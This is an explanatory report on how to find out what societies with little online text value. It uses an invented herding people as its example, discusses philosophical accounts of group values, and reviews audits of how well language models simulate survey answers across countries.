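# Finding out what societies with little online text value

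## What the problem is and where the evidence can come from

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. People ask such models for advice on family quarrels, farming, law and illness, and companies and governments build services on them. Much of that advice depends on values. A *value* is a lasting view of what is good, right or important that guides a person's judgements across many situations, such as the view that children owe obedience to their parents or that land belongs to whoever works it. As *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) notes, values are broadly shared but still vary between individuals and societies, so a model that serves many societies needs some knowledge of each one's values.

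For Japan or Brazil, that picture is based on an enormous written record. Other societies have a *low digital footprint*, meaning their members have produced little text or other data that reaches the public web. Anyone who needs to know what such a society values has to use other evidence, or judge whether someone else has used it properly.

This report uses an invented people as its example throughout, and every number about them is fictional. They are 300,000 herders in a country of 10 million, or 3% of the population. Their language has no written form, and few of them have internet access. The question is whether most of them think elders should settle land disputes.

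### How a model comes by its picture of a society

Training has two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each point computes a probability for every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty across the whole collection. The model learns Japanese attitudes to ageing parents from the text, without anyone entering them separately, because learning them improves its predictions of Japanese novels and advice columns.

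The averaging hurts small societies. If text about the herders makes up one ten-millionth of the collection, it will account for about one ten-millionth of the penalty on average, and a model that predicts all of it badly will score almost as well as one that predicts it perfectly. Developers can give scarce text more weight, but this helps only where some text exists. The model has plenty of text about other herders, elders in general, and land law in countries with working courts, and it will use that material to produce a fluent answer about these herders. The answer will read much like one about Japan, so a user cannot tell from the wording how little text about the herders the model learned from.

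In the second stage, *preference training*, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. In a common version, the developer trains a second model to score answers according to these judgements, then tunes the language model towards answers that score well. Some developers use another model to make some of the comparisons, following written principles. This stage shapes the language model's knowledge less than its manner and judgement, such as how frank to be, what counts as offensive, and whether to send a quarrelling family to a lawyer or to a grandmother. The judgements reflect the views of the raters and of the company that wrote their instructions. A herder without a written language or an internet connection is unlikely to be one of the raters, so preference training will not supply what pretraining lacked about the herder's society, and it may well give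 the model somebody else's values instead. *Calibrated to Whom* (2026) reviews studies that gave models value questionnaires and reports that the answers were repeatedly close to those of people in the United States or other Western countries, even when the questions were in another language.

### Why the text is missing

Any of four causes can leave a society with little online text, and people often confuse them. Each calls for its own remedy, which may do nothing about the others.

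**Few people online.** ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports from the same edition that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, against 32% in low-income ones, and 82% of city dwellers, against 63% of rural people. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put the figure for Africa at 36%, though the agency has since revised its worldwide estimate for that year. Lack of mobile coverage explains only part of this. Mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africa's population, but 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to figures from the mobile operators' association GSMA in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*.

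The people who get online also differ from those who don't. Worldwide, they are somewhat more likely to be men, and more likely to be young and urban. If the herders follow the same pattern, the few who post anything will include disproportionately many young men who have moved to town, and their views on the authority of elders are a poor guide to what the rest think. Many users publish nothing, and their private messages, such as a voice message to a cousin, never reach a public web page.

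**Oral life.** People in a society can talk a great deal and leave no text. González Senosiain (2026), in *The AI That Still Does Not Know How to Listen*, reports from a summit in Accra where one speaker described language technology in Ghana as a problem of voice, not text, since many of the people it should help speak their language but don't read or write it. Recordings could fill the gap in principle. The same speaker compared Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, with a local project that had 16 hours. Somebody has to record the speech, usually transcribe and label it, and get permission to reuse it. The herders' debates about grazing land would answer the question better than most documents, but they go through none of these steps.

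**Pages that crawlers miss or mislabel.** Many builders of language models start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. By Common Crawl's count, its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Software labels each page by language, and builders use the labels to select text. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by Data Science for Social Impact, a laboratory at the University of Pretoria, describes how the laboratory gathered African text. It gives the example of a Hausa page labelled "Arabic", which anyone filtering for Hausa would miss. The laboratory helped to build a test set of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, labelled by people who speak them. On that test, the biggest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower on a 100-point scale than tools made for recognising languages.

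Those special tools also have problems. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) found in *CommonLID*, the paper that presents the test set, that earlier evaluations overstate accuracy for many languages on web text. For many small languages, the only text available to train a labelling tool is religious, much of it from Bible translations, and at least one popular tool is biased towards religious pages when it sorts the web. The text that remains after sorting may therefore reflect the values in translated scripture and reveal little about what the speakers think.

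This third cause is probably the easiest to treat. In one campaign, 85 contributors in 19 countries listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for the crawler. The Pretoria laboratory credits the campaign with 343,000 additional African-language pages in the crawl of late 2025, and pages in Setswana rose by 279%. Common Crawl now asks speakers of any language other than English to send in addresses. But a better crawler can find only what people have written. *Local languages in the web*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, measured Swahili at 0.77% of pages and Hausa at 0.16% on sites under the .africa domain, where one might expect local languages to be common. A better crawler would not help the herders, because they have no web pages.

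**Text by outsiders.** Officials, missionaries, aid agencies, journalists and anthropologists write about peoples who do not write about themselves. For the herders, this may be the only text. Some of it will be careful, but outsiders chose the subjects. A newspaper in the capital covers the herders when a land dispute turns violent, and a model that learns from fifty such articles will associate the herders with disputes that elders failed to settle. Outsiders can also damage a language's own record. Global Voices (2026), summarising other outlets, describes people who try to close the gap by putting more material in small languages online. This material is often full of machine-translation errors that the people posting it lack the expertise to notice. The pages stay online, and developers train models on them.

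### African languages in the data and in the models

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Common Crawl's labels recognise only 28 of them. According to the Pretoria laboratory, pages in all African languages together make up 0.057% of the archive, a record high reached after the campaign for new web addresses. If that share held in the October 2026 crawl, the crawl contains about 1.2 million such pages.

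*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure, with African languages making up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text for training models. The two figures measure different things, because the FineWeb2 figure leaves English out of the total and counts Arabic dialects such as Moroccan among the African languages. Russian alone makes up 13.3% of the same collection.

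Totals of either kind make the small languages look better represented than they are. When the Pretoria laboratory pooled the best open sources it could find and removed duplicates and scraps, it had 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, less than 1% of what a general-purpose model trains on. About half of those tokens were in Afrikaans and Swahili, while 86 languages had fewer than 10,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long magazine article. More than 1,700 African languages were not in the pool, and an unwritten language like the herders' would be among them.

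The number of African languages that models support depends heavily on what counts as support. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2025) counted 42 in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, which leaves about 98% without any support. The makers of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, two of the large commercial models in their review, had published no clear list of languages, so the count rests on smaller and older models. A looser definition gives a much higher number. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) mentions two specialised research models that cover about 517 African languages.

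A model may be trained on a language and still be unable to hold a conversation in it. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a range of African languages and checked whether it replied in the same language. It did so in Swahili, but in Fon, Oromo, Tigrinya and Bambara, among others, it often failed or fell back on English. GPT-4o also tended to perform better in languages with more text in FineWeb2. Across 14 languages, the rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, though the researchers warn that 14 is a small sample. They judged 15 African languages fully ready for inclusion in AI safety tests, 10 mostly ready and 33 "emerging", and put every other language on the continent in a class that needs foundational support. Newer models probably do better on the languages in the middle of that range, but it is hard to see how they could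 do much better on languages with no text.

All these figures describe languages rather than societies. If a small people writes in Spanish, its text is counted in the Spanish total and can't be distinguished from the rest. And a model could one day translate the herders' speech perfectly without having been trained on anything a herder ever said about elders.

### Who has to decide, and what a wrong answer does

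Someone ends up answering the question about elders even if the evidence is poor. A developer who sets a model's default behaviour answers it, perhaps without noticing, when the model advises a user from the region on a quarrel over grazing land. A public body may need an answer before it writes land rules or commissions a service in local languages. Some governments have started to collect their own material. *Africa’s AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to build models for the country's languages. A researcher may want only to describe the herders correctly, but the next model may train on the published description.

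The model can err in either direction. Suppose most herders want elders to decide, but the model treats a court as the obvious choice. It will steer people towards a distant office that works in a language they may not read, and a ministry that relies on the model may leave the elders out of its procedure. Now suppose most herders have lost faith in the elders, perhaps because the elders favour their own kin. A model trained on a hundred sentences about respect for tradition will report that the herders still trust them, and officials who therefore defer to "custom" will send the losing party back to elders it distrusts. This second mistake is easier to miss because it looks like cultural sensitivity.

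Ordinary products improve partly because users complain. Few herders will ever see what a model produces about them, so few will complain, and the error can persist from version to version. Global Voices describes a broader form of the same harm, in which people come to treat the outlook of well-resourced countries as universal.

### Where evidence can come from

Web text is the cheapest source of evidence, but nearly all of what it contains about the herders was written by other people. A researcher can also ask a language model to predict what members of the society would say, which takes minutes but draws on much the same text. A more modest use of models is to suggest what to ask about. *LKValues* (2026), a study by a Sri Lankan team, had several chatbots search the internet for values that international questionnaires might have missed, turned 15 of the suggestions into survey questions,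 and had people answer them.

In a survey, researchers ask a sample of the population the same questions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses the World Values Survey, an international programme, as its human benchmark because other kinds of evidence lack comparable coverage across many countries. Small peoples are hard to study this way because few of their members appear in a national sample. A proportional sample of 1,000 people would include about 30 herders. In fieldwork, researchers visit the herders with someone who speaks the language, interview them, and watch how they settle a dispute. Where other researchers have surveyed neighbouring societies, especially other herding peoples, those results can serve as a first guess at the herders' views until someone can ask the herders themselves.

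## Deciding whose values are meant and what it is for a society to hold them

The question "Do most herders think elders should settle land disputes?" leaves open who counts as a herder, and it assumes that a society values whatever most of its members favour. Two competent researchers who decide those points differently can report opposite results from the same interviews.

### Choosing the group

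*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual preferences are not enough, because proper behaviour often depends on relationships and shared expectations. If so, a developer can't avoid dealing with groups by having a model learn each user's values from that user's own requests. This approach would also miss most of the herders, because few of them will ever type a request.

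The state is the most convenient unit because laws, censuses and most large surveys follow its borders, but it is nearly useless for studying the herders. Suppose 20% of the country's other inhabitants want elders to settle land disputes. If no herders want this, the national figure is 19.4%, and if all of them do, it is 22.4%. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it could hardly distinguish the two cases.

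A language group is the obvious unit for people who build language models, because they already sort their material by language, but it would leave out herders' children who grew up in town speaking only the national language and include traders who learned the herders' language to sell them salt. An ethnic group is closer to what most people mean by a society, but officials, neighbours and the herders themselves may disagree about who belongs, for example when a woman marries in. If each valley has its own elders, a single valley may be the right unit, because an average over one valley that trusts its elders and another that despises them would describe neither. No single sign of membership works well, which is why Yao and colleagues screened participants on several at once, including residence, language, family background and how people identify themselves.

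The choice of whom to count can reverse a result. Suppose 60,000 of the 300,000 herders now live in towns, and 30% of them favour the elders, compared with 54% of the 240,000 still on the pastures. The elders then have majority support on the pastures but only 49.2% support among all herders.

It makes sense to choose whose values to study based on the decision that depends on the answer. A ministry writing rules for the pastures needs the views of everyone who uses the pastures, including farmers with neighboring fields, even though they aren't members of the herding people. A developer who wants a model to describe the herders correctly can leave the farmers out.

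### Four things "the herders value it" could mean

On one account, a society holds a value when most of its members endorse it. Philosophers call this a summative account because it adds up individual views. An interviewer can check whether most members endorse a value, and a poor widow's view counts as much as a clan head's. But "The herders favour the elders" is equally true at 51% and at 95%, and nothing in the idea of a society explains why the threshold should be half. A researcher can avoid most of this problem by reporting the *value distribution*, the shares of the population that give each possible answer. A harder problem is that private opinions, however common, may have little effect on how people treat one another.

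**Members expect it of one another.** A *social norm* is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect the same of them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it more exactly in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Enough people must know that the rule exists and which situations it covers, and must prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to. For some people those beliefs are enough, while others comply only if they also think that someone may punish or reward them.

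A norm in this sense can exist even if nobody is seen obeying it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik of Uganda, as the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described them in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. The duty to return favours was real enough to make people hide from it. (Later researchers have disputed much of Turnbull's portrait, which should worry anyone who relies on a single outsider's account.)

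Expectations explain behaviour that private opinion does not. A herder who asks whether to take a cousin to court needs to know whether the neighbours will shun him for it, and their doubts about the elders won't help him if they never voice them. But it would be strange to say that a society values a rule most of its members dislike. Bicchieri shows how such rules survive. Each woman in a community may dislike wearing a veil, take the other women's veils as a sign of conviction, and go on wearing her own. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. She also cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would.

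**The group has committed itself to it.** The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that summative accounts miss what people ordinarily mean when they say that a group believes something. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), Gilbert describes what she thinks they mean. Each person openly shows that they are ready to commit together with the others, and all of them know that this has happened. They are then committed as a body. Normally no one can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the others keep to it and to rebuke them if they don't. For values, the commitment is to believe as a body that a thing has a certain value, according to a passage from Gilbert quoted in De Vecchi's *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue* (2015). Members must talk and act together as a single believer would, whatever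 they think privately.

At a clan assembly, the head of each household might declare that land quarrels go to the elders. If one of them later takes a land quarrel to court, the others can tell him "we agreed", which is a stronger complaint than "most of us prefer the elders". Gilbert's account explains this difference well.

Gilbert's account fits a whole people less easily. Aguisoul (2022) observes in *Group Belief* that philosophers who reject the summative account usually argue from committees, research groups and governments, and seldom from groups like the Finns. Gilbert has argued elsewhere that large populations can be jointly committed too. For the herders, though, a researcher would need evidence that people who never speak at assemblies, perhaps including most women, had openly joined in the commitment. De Vecchi objects that Gilbert treats a value as just another thing to believe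 and neglects how values such as solidarity hold a group together.

Shokri, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, proposes a middle position. A sufficient majority of the members must hold the view for reasons that concern the group, and must also believe that most other members hold it. They need not declare the view publicly, but a majority whose members do not know they are a majority does not count.

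A society might be said to hold a value if its members would endorse it on reflection. If half the herders distrust the elders because of a false rumour about a bribe, their answers this month are a poor guide to what they value. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, with the fullest possible imaginative grasp of what it would be like. On this view, a society can be wrong about its own values, which seems right.

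Nobody can observe ideal conditions, so someone has to decide what they are. An official who says that the herders would prefer courts "if they understood them" may be reporting his own preference. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, offers a rough test. Organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefings and time to discuss them in small groups, and then repeat the survey. The organisers still write the briefings, so their own views may influence the results.

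### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

An experiment in Riyadh shows how much people's own views can differ from the views they think others hold. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and seated them in sessions of about 30, each drawn from one part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. The men said anonymously, on their phones, whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Of the 500, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men underestimated agreement in their own session.

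The researchers next showed a random half of the men the true figures for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up to a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who saw the figures, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others. Phone calls three to five months later yielded 381 usable responses. In these, 16.2% of the informed men said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others, and 5.8% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1.1%. Slightly more of the informed men's wives had a job outside the home (9.4% against 7.4%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

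If majority endorsement is the test, these men clearly accepted women's right to work. They don't seem to have been agreeing out of politeness. In a separate online survey of about 1,500 married men across the country, 82% agreed when researchers asked them directly. The estimate was 80% when men reported only how many statements on a list they supported, which hid their answer on this one. Someone judging by behaviour would have concluded the opposite, because only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home. The experiment suggests that misjudged norms were part of the reason, but they can't be all of it, since most men still took the gift card after seeing the figures.

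Gilbert's conditions do not seem to have been met. In a further survey, most men said they very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, so it is hard to see when they could have made any commitment together. The researchers did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the figures, so nobody knows whether the men changed their minds on reflection.

The median guess was 67%, so most men in those rooms believed that a majority agreed with them but misjudged its size, which is not a textbook case of pluralistic ignorance. When the phone interviewers asked about neighbours in general, men who had not seen the figures guessed 44% on average. The same man may see himself as part of the majority in one group and the minority in another. All 500 participants were men with smartphones and at least some college education. Their answers can show what such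 men think about women's work, but a claim about what Saudis think would need a sample that includes women.

People also don't always misjudge others' views in the same direction. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) drew on a survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. When asked about giving women priority for leadership jobs, people underestimated support in less gender-equal countries and overestimated it in more gender-equal ones. A researcher who hears from one herder what "people here" think therefore can't correct the account by a standard amount, and will have to ask the other people.

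### When majorities contradict one another

If a researcher uses majority endorsement as the standard and asks several questions, the majority answers may be inconsistent with one another. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a theorem about it in 2002. For example, three herders might all accept that elders should settle land disputes if and only if the elders both know the history of the land and judge fairly between families.

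| | Elders know the history | Elders judge fairly | Elders should settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ado | yes | yes | yes |
| Beru | yes | no | no |
| Cala | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each herder's views are consistent, but majorities hold that the elders know the history, that they judge fairly, and that they should not settle disputes. Together, these three views contradict the rule that everyone accepts. This can happen in a large group too. If 40% of the herders think the elders are both knowledgeable and fair, 25% think they are only knowledgeable, 25% only fair and 10% neither, then 65% think the elders are knowledgeable and 65% think they are fair, but only 40% think they should settle disputes.

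List and Pettit proved that when propositions are linked in this way, no method of counting views that meets three conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group views. The conditions are that the method accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all people alike and applies the same test to every proposition.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to put only the two qualities to a vote and derive the conclusion, which favours the elders. Another is to put only the conclusion to a vote, which goes against them. A third is to count as the group's view only what more than two thirds accept. If the elders' knowledge and fairness both pass that test, fewer than a third of the herders reject each, so fewer than two thirds can reject the conclusion, and the contradiction cannot arise. But with the percentages above, the herders would have no group view on any of the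 three points.

Someone describing values would probably do better to keep each person's answers together than to force a single group view. A model that learned only the three majority answers would praise the elders' knowledge and fairness, then direct people to court without being able to explain why.

Even consistent answers can mislead if a researcher picks just one of them. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) reports a survey of 477 students at King Saud University in Riyadh. Like the married men, the students overwhelmingly agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But only 14% of the male students and 23% of the female students disagreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job. People can think something should be allowed and still see drawbacks in it, so a researcher who asked only one of these questions could make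 the students look like reformers or traditionalists, depending on the question.

The study is also relevant to the hope that giving people a few more facts will reveal what they would endorse on reflection. Some students learned how many of their fellow students supported women working. One of their related beliefs then became less favourable to working women, and the others did not change.

### Whose voice becomes "the culture"

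Some critics think the phrase "the herders' values" itself causes harm. Susan Moller Okin, a political theorist, argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that defenders of minority cultures look closely at differences between groups but seldom at differences within them. A group's spokesmen are often its older men, and many of the customs they defend govern marriage, inheritance and the home, to women's disadvantage. She wanted women, especially young women, to participate fully in any negotiation over a group's rights, since older women may have an interest in preserving the existing order.

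The philosopher Uma Narayan rejected the idea that cultures are self-contained and unchanging. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), she described how powerful members of a community call some changes harmless and others a betrayal of tradition. For example, an elder who uses a motorcycle and a phone may still call a widow's claim to land an attack on the herders' way of life. Outsiders can also influence what counts as tradition. In Narayan's best-known case, colonial officials and Indian elites came to treat sati, the burning of widows, as a central Indian tradition, although only some communities practised it.

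This criticism applies strongly to the question of whether herders trust their elders, because a visitor who wants to find out will usually meet the elders first.

Narayan still allowed for generalisation, but asked people to check each generalisation's accuracy and its political effects. A survey that reports women and men, young and old, rich and poor separately partly meets that demand. Okin drew a sharper response from Azizah al-Hibri, a legal scholar who accused her, in a 1999 collection, of judging other women's traditions from outside. Many women defend customs that outsiders find oppressive, and someone who dismisses their answers as the product of those customs silences them a second time. That reply has force, but the women may still be answering under pressure.

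There is also a practical reason to keep describing what the herders value, since models will answer questions about their land whether or not anyone has asked the herders. The critics' case seems decisive against unqualified claims about "the culture" and against relying on its leaders to describe it, but it is a much weaker reason to stop asking the herders what they value. Who may speak for them in a negotiation is a separate matter.

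### What people value and what weight it deserves

Suppose researchers doing careful fieldwork find that 70% of herders want elders to settle land disputes, and that elders hardly ever award land to widows. The 70% figure describes what people value. Whether a ministry should defer to that preference, or a model should recommend that a widow go to the elders, is a normative question that researchers cannot answer with a survey. This is true for all four meanings of a society's values, because a view can be popular, enforced, solemnly agreed or carefully considered and still be unjust.

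A relativist holds that moral standards belong to particular societies and that no neutral standard stands above them. The American Anthropological Association took roughly this position in 1947, when it warned the United Nations against a declaration of human rights that merely reflected Western values. It had grounds for the warning, since colonial governments had often presented their own customs as what reason required.

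But relativism faces the same difficulties in deciding which group counts as the society. The widow belongs to her valley, to the herders and to a country whose courts might side with her, and the relativist has to explain which of these sets the standard. If the standard is whatever most members think, a herder who campaigns for widows' land is wrong until most members agree with her. In 1972, the British philosopher Bernard Williams identified another flaw in the popular version of relativism. It holds that "right" can only mean right for a given society, yet it concludes that nobody should interfere with another society, which is a rule for all societies.

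Universalists hold that some claims bind everyone. Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities sets out what every person should be able to do and be, and a widow who cannot hold property lacks one of these capabilities. Critics usually object that particular people write such lists and that a term like "a fair hearing" needs local interpretation before it settles anything. Universalists can accept much of this. They can also give local values weight on universal grounds, because people everywhere have a claim to run their own affairs and because advice that ignores what the neighbours value may hurt the person who follows it. The philosopher David Wong takes a middle position in *Natural Moralities* (2006), arguing that more than one morality can be true but that human nature and the need to cooperate rule many out.

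Someone measuring values does not have to settle this dispute, and should try to keep it from affecting the figures. An official may be tempted to overstate support for the elders out of admiration for custom, or to understate it to protect widows. If the official reports it honestly, a widow who consults a model can learn that most herders would take her case to the elders, that elders rarely rule in favor of widows, and that she can go to court.

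### A written target

It helps to write these choices down before anyone starts interviewing, when nobody yet knows which choice would give the more welcome answer. For the herders, the document could be as short as this:

The population is everyone aged 18 or over in the country who identifies as one of the herding people and whose household claims a right to graze the shared pastures. People who have moved to town count if their household keeps such a claim. Neighbouring farmers do not count, and the ministry should ask them separately. The main question is "When two households quarrel over grazing land, who should settle it?", with the options of elders, a court, a government officer, or someone else. The ministry should report the share giving each answer, for the whole population and then by sex, age, and town or pasture, and write "most herders" only where more than half give the same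 answer. It should also ask whether the elders know the history of the land and whether they judge fairly, and keep each person's answers together. To learn what herders expect of one another, it should ask what share of other herders would choose the elders and whether a person who went to court could expect blame, and report these answers separately from what herders favour. It should record any rule that an assembly has openly adopted and who took part, but not treat the rule as evidence of what absent people think. It should not adjust any answer to what herders would supposedly say if they knew more. The figures describe what herders value, and whoever uses them must argue separately for how much weight they deserve.

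## What a language model says about a society it has read little about

Once the ministry has written down its question, the cheapest way to answer it is to ask a language model. In *survey simulation*, also called silicon sampling, researchers prompt a model to answer a questionnaire as members of a population would. The resulting percentages would look just as plausible if the model knew nothing about the herders, so the ministry should test the model first. The usual test is to compare the model's answers with those that real people have already given in a survey.

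### How to audit a model

An auditor starts with multiple-choice questions from a good survey of a society as similar to the target as possible. No survey of the herders exists, so the auditor would have to use one of a neighbouring herding people or, failing that, of the country as a whole. The auditor describes a respondent to the model, such as a low-income woman aged 25 to 44 from a certain country, then gives it the question and the options and asks for a single letter.

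A single answer letter reveals little, because even the most common answer leaves out everyone who disagrees. The auditor needs the model's full prediction of how answers are distributed across the society. To get it, the auditor can read off the probability that the model computes for each letter, ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or ask the model to state the percentages.

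The way an auditor gets answers from a model can affect the model's score, so part of a poor score may come from the method. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that models tuned to follow instructions did considerably better when they stated percentages. However, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, an audit by Xiaowen Jian and colleagues, found that reading the probabilities and counting 100 repeated answers gave nearly the same distributions.

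The next step is to measure how far the model's distribution is from the human one. Comparing averages won't do, since a society split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one where everybody answers 3. Many audits use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Call the human shares p, the model's shares q, and the halfway point between them m, so that m = (p + q)/2 for each answer. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

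where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. Each sum measures how badly the halfway distribution describes one of the two originals. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose fieldwork finds that 70% of herders want elders to settle land disputes and 30% want something else, while the model predicts 40% and 60%. The shares halfway between the fieldwork and the prediction are 55% and 45%.

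- Human sum: 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45) = 0.244 − 0.175, or about 0.068
- Model sum: 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.45) = −0.184 + 0.249, or about 0.065
- Divergence: half of each, or about 0.067

That looks tiny for an error that turns a large majority into a minority. Some audits subtract the divergence from 1 and call the result accuracy, which here would be 0.93. Others take the square root first, which would make it 0.74. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version. The measure also ignores the order of the answers, so mistaking "very important" for "rather important" counts as much as mistaking it for "not at all important".

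It helps to ask what someone who knew nothing would have scored. Hu and colleagues build this into their measure, which in its basic form is

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of a uniform guess)

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and a uniform guess gives every answer the same share. For the herders, a uniform guess of 50% would be off by 20 points and the model is off by 30, so the model scores −50. The same prediction can have an "accuracy" of 0.93 on one scale and score worse than a uniform guess on the other.

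### Which countries the models get wrong

Jian and colleagues ran this kind of audit on 59 countries, using 160 questions from the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round and nine models released for anyone to run. They divided each country's respondents into groups defined by two traits, such as low-income women, and kept the 2,420 groups with more than ten respondents. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the divergence and averaged it over the groups in each country.

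Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 for the weakest model to 0.74 for the strongest, GLM-4-9B, though this doesn't mean that GLM-4-9B got 74% of the answers right. Within each model, the best-simulated country scored between 0.10 and 0.14 higher than the worst, so the choice of model made more difference than the country, at least on this scale. The models did better on Australia, North America and Europe than on Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

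For most of the models, accuracy rose with a country's income per head, the share of its people who use the internet, and ratings of how well it is governed. These three tend to rise together, so the correlations can't show which of them matters, or whether the real cause is the amount of text. Jian and colleagues found no consistent link between the models' accuracy and how much a country's people disagree among themselves, which counts against the idea that the models did worse on some countries because opinion there is more divided.

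What the models substitute for missing knowledge probably matters more than their average error. When asked how far they trust their family, more than 95% of Iraqis answered "completely", compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. If we reduce the answers to "completely" and everything else, the divergence between the predicted and actual answers is about 0.03 for the United States and about 0.28 for Iraq, roughly nine times as large. On more than half the questions, the model's predictions for Iraqis were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis' answers.

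This result is worrying for anyone interested in the herders. Iraqis were close to unanimous, and a value that nearly everyone in a society shares should be the easiest kind to get right, yet the model got it wrong even when the prompt named Iraq. Jian and colleagues suggest that heavy exposure to better-documented countries gives the model a default that naming Iraq doesn't override. They also tried to correct the models with extra information and further training, with mixed results.

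Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, had already linked this kind of error to language. They put 94 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4o in 21 languages, asking it to answer as a citizen of a country where people speak that language. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the real average by at least half of that average. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

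The rule for counting errors is crude. An answer of 3 is wrong where the real average is 2, but an answer of 5 passes where the real average is 8, so a model can be marked wrong more often for a country just because its people tend to choose low numbers. The correlation also weakened when Kazemi and colleagues left out languages that several countries share. They found a stronger correlation, 72%, in the older GPT-4-turbo, which suggests that developers can reduce it. But part of the change came from GPT-4o doing worse than GPT-4-turbo on some well-documented languages, especially American English.

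Hausa had the smallest share of websites among the languages studied, about 0.0001%. The herders' language has no websites, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the trend line can't be extended to it.

### What the country's name contributes

A model's roughly correct answers about a country might reflect detailed information about its people, or just one general impression associated with the country's name. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tried to find out which. Wang took 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey and had two small open models answer 42 of its questions as each of these people. The full description of each person contained 20 facts, including age, education, income, politics and household size. Wang then added and removed facts to see which ones helped.

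For each question, Wang correlated the model's 30 country averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means the model has the order backwards. The table gives the median correlation over the 42 questions for Qwen 2.5-7B, the better of the two models.

| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
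|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country name alone | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country name | 0.52 |
| Full description with all 20 facts | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, with no model | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the model's accuracy came from the country's name, and adding further facts about the person did not consistently improve it. Details of income and education made the country averages less accurate. When Wang assigned people to the wrong country, the model's answers matched their real country less well than when it was given no country name.

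The simulated answers were close to worthless as predictions of individuals. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's real answers and the simulated ones was never above 0.03. An ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and politics reached 0.21, so these facts contained some information that the model failed to use. When Wang ran the same prompts twice, 95% of the variation among a country's simulated people was random. The ministry's written target requires results by sex, by age, and by town or pasture. A model will fill in such a table, but on this evidence the differences between its rows would mean very little.

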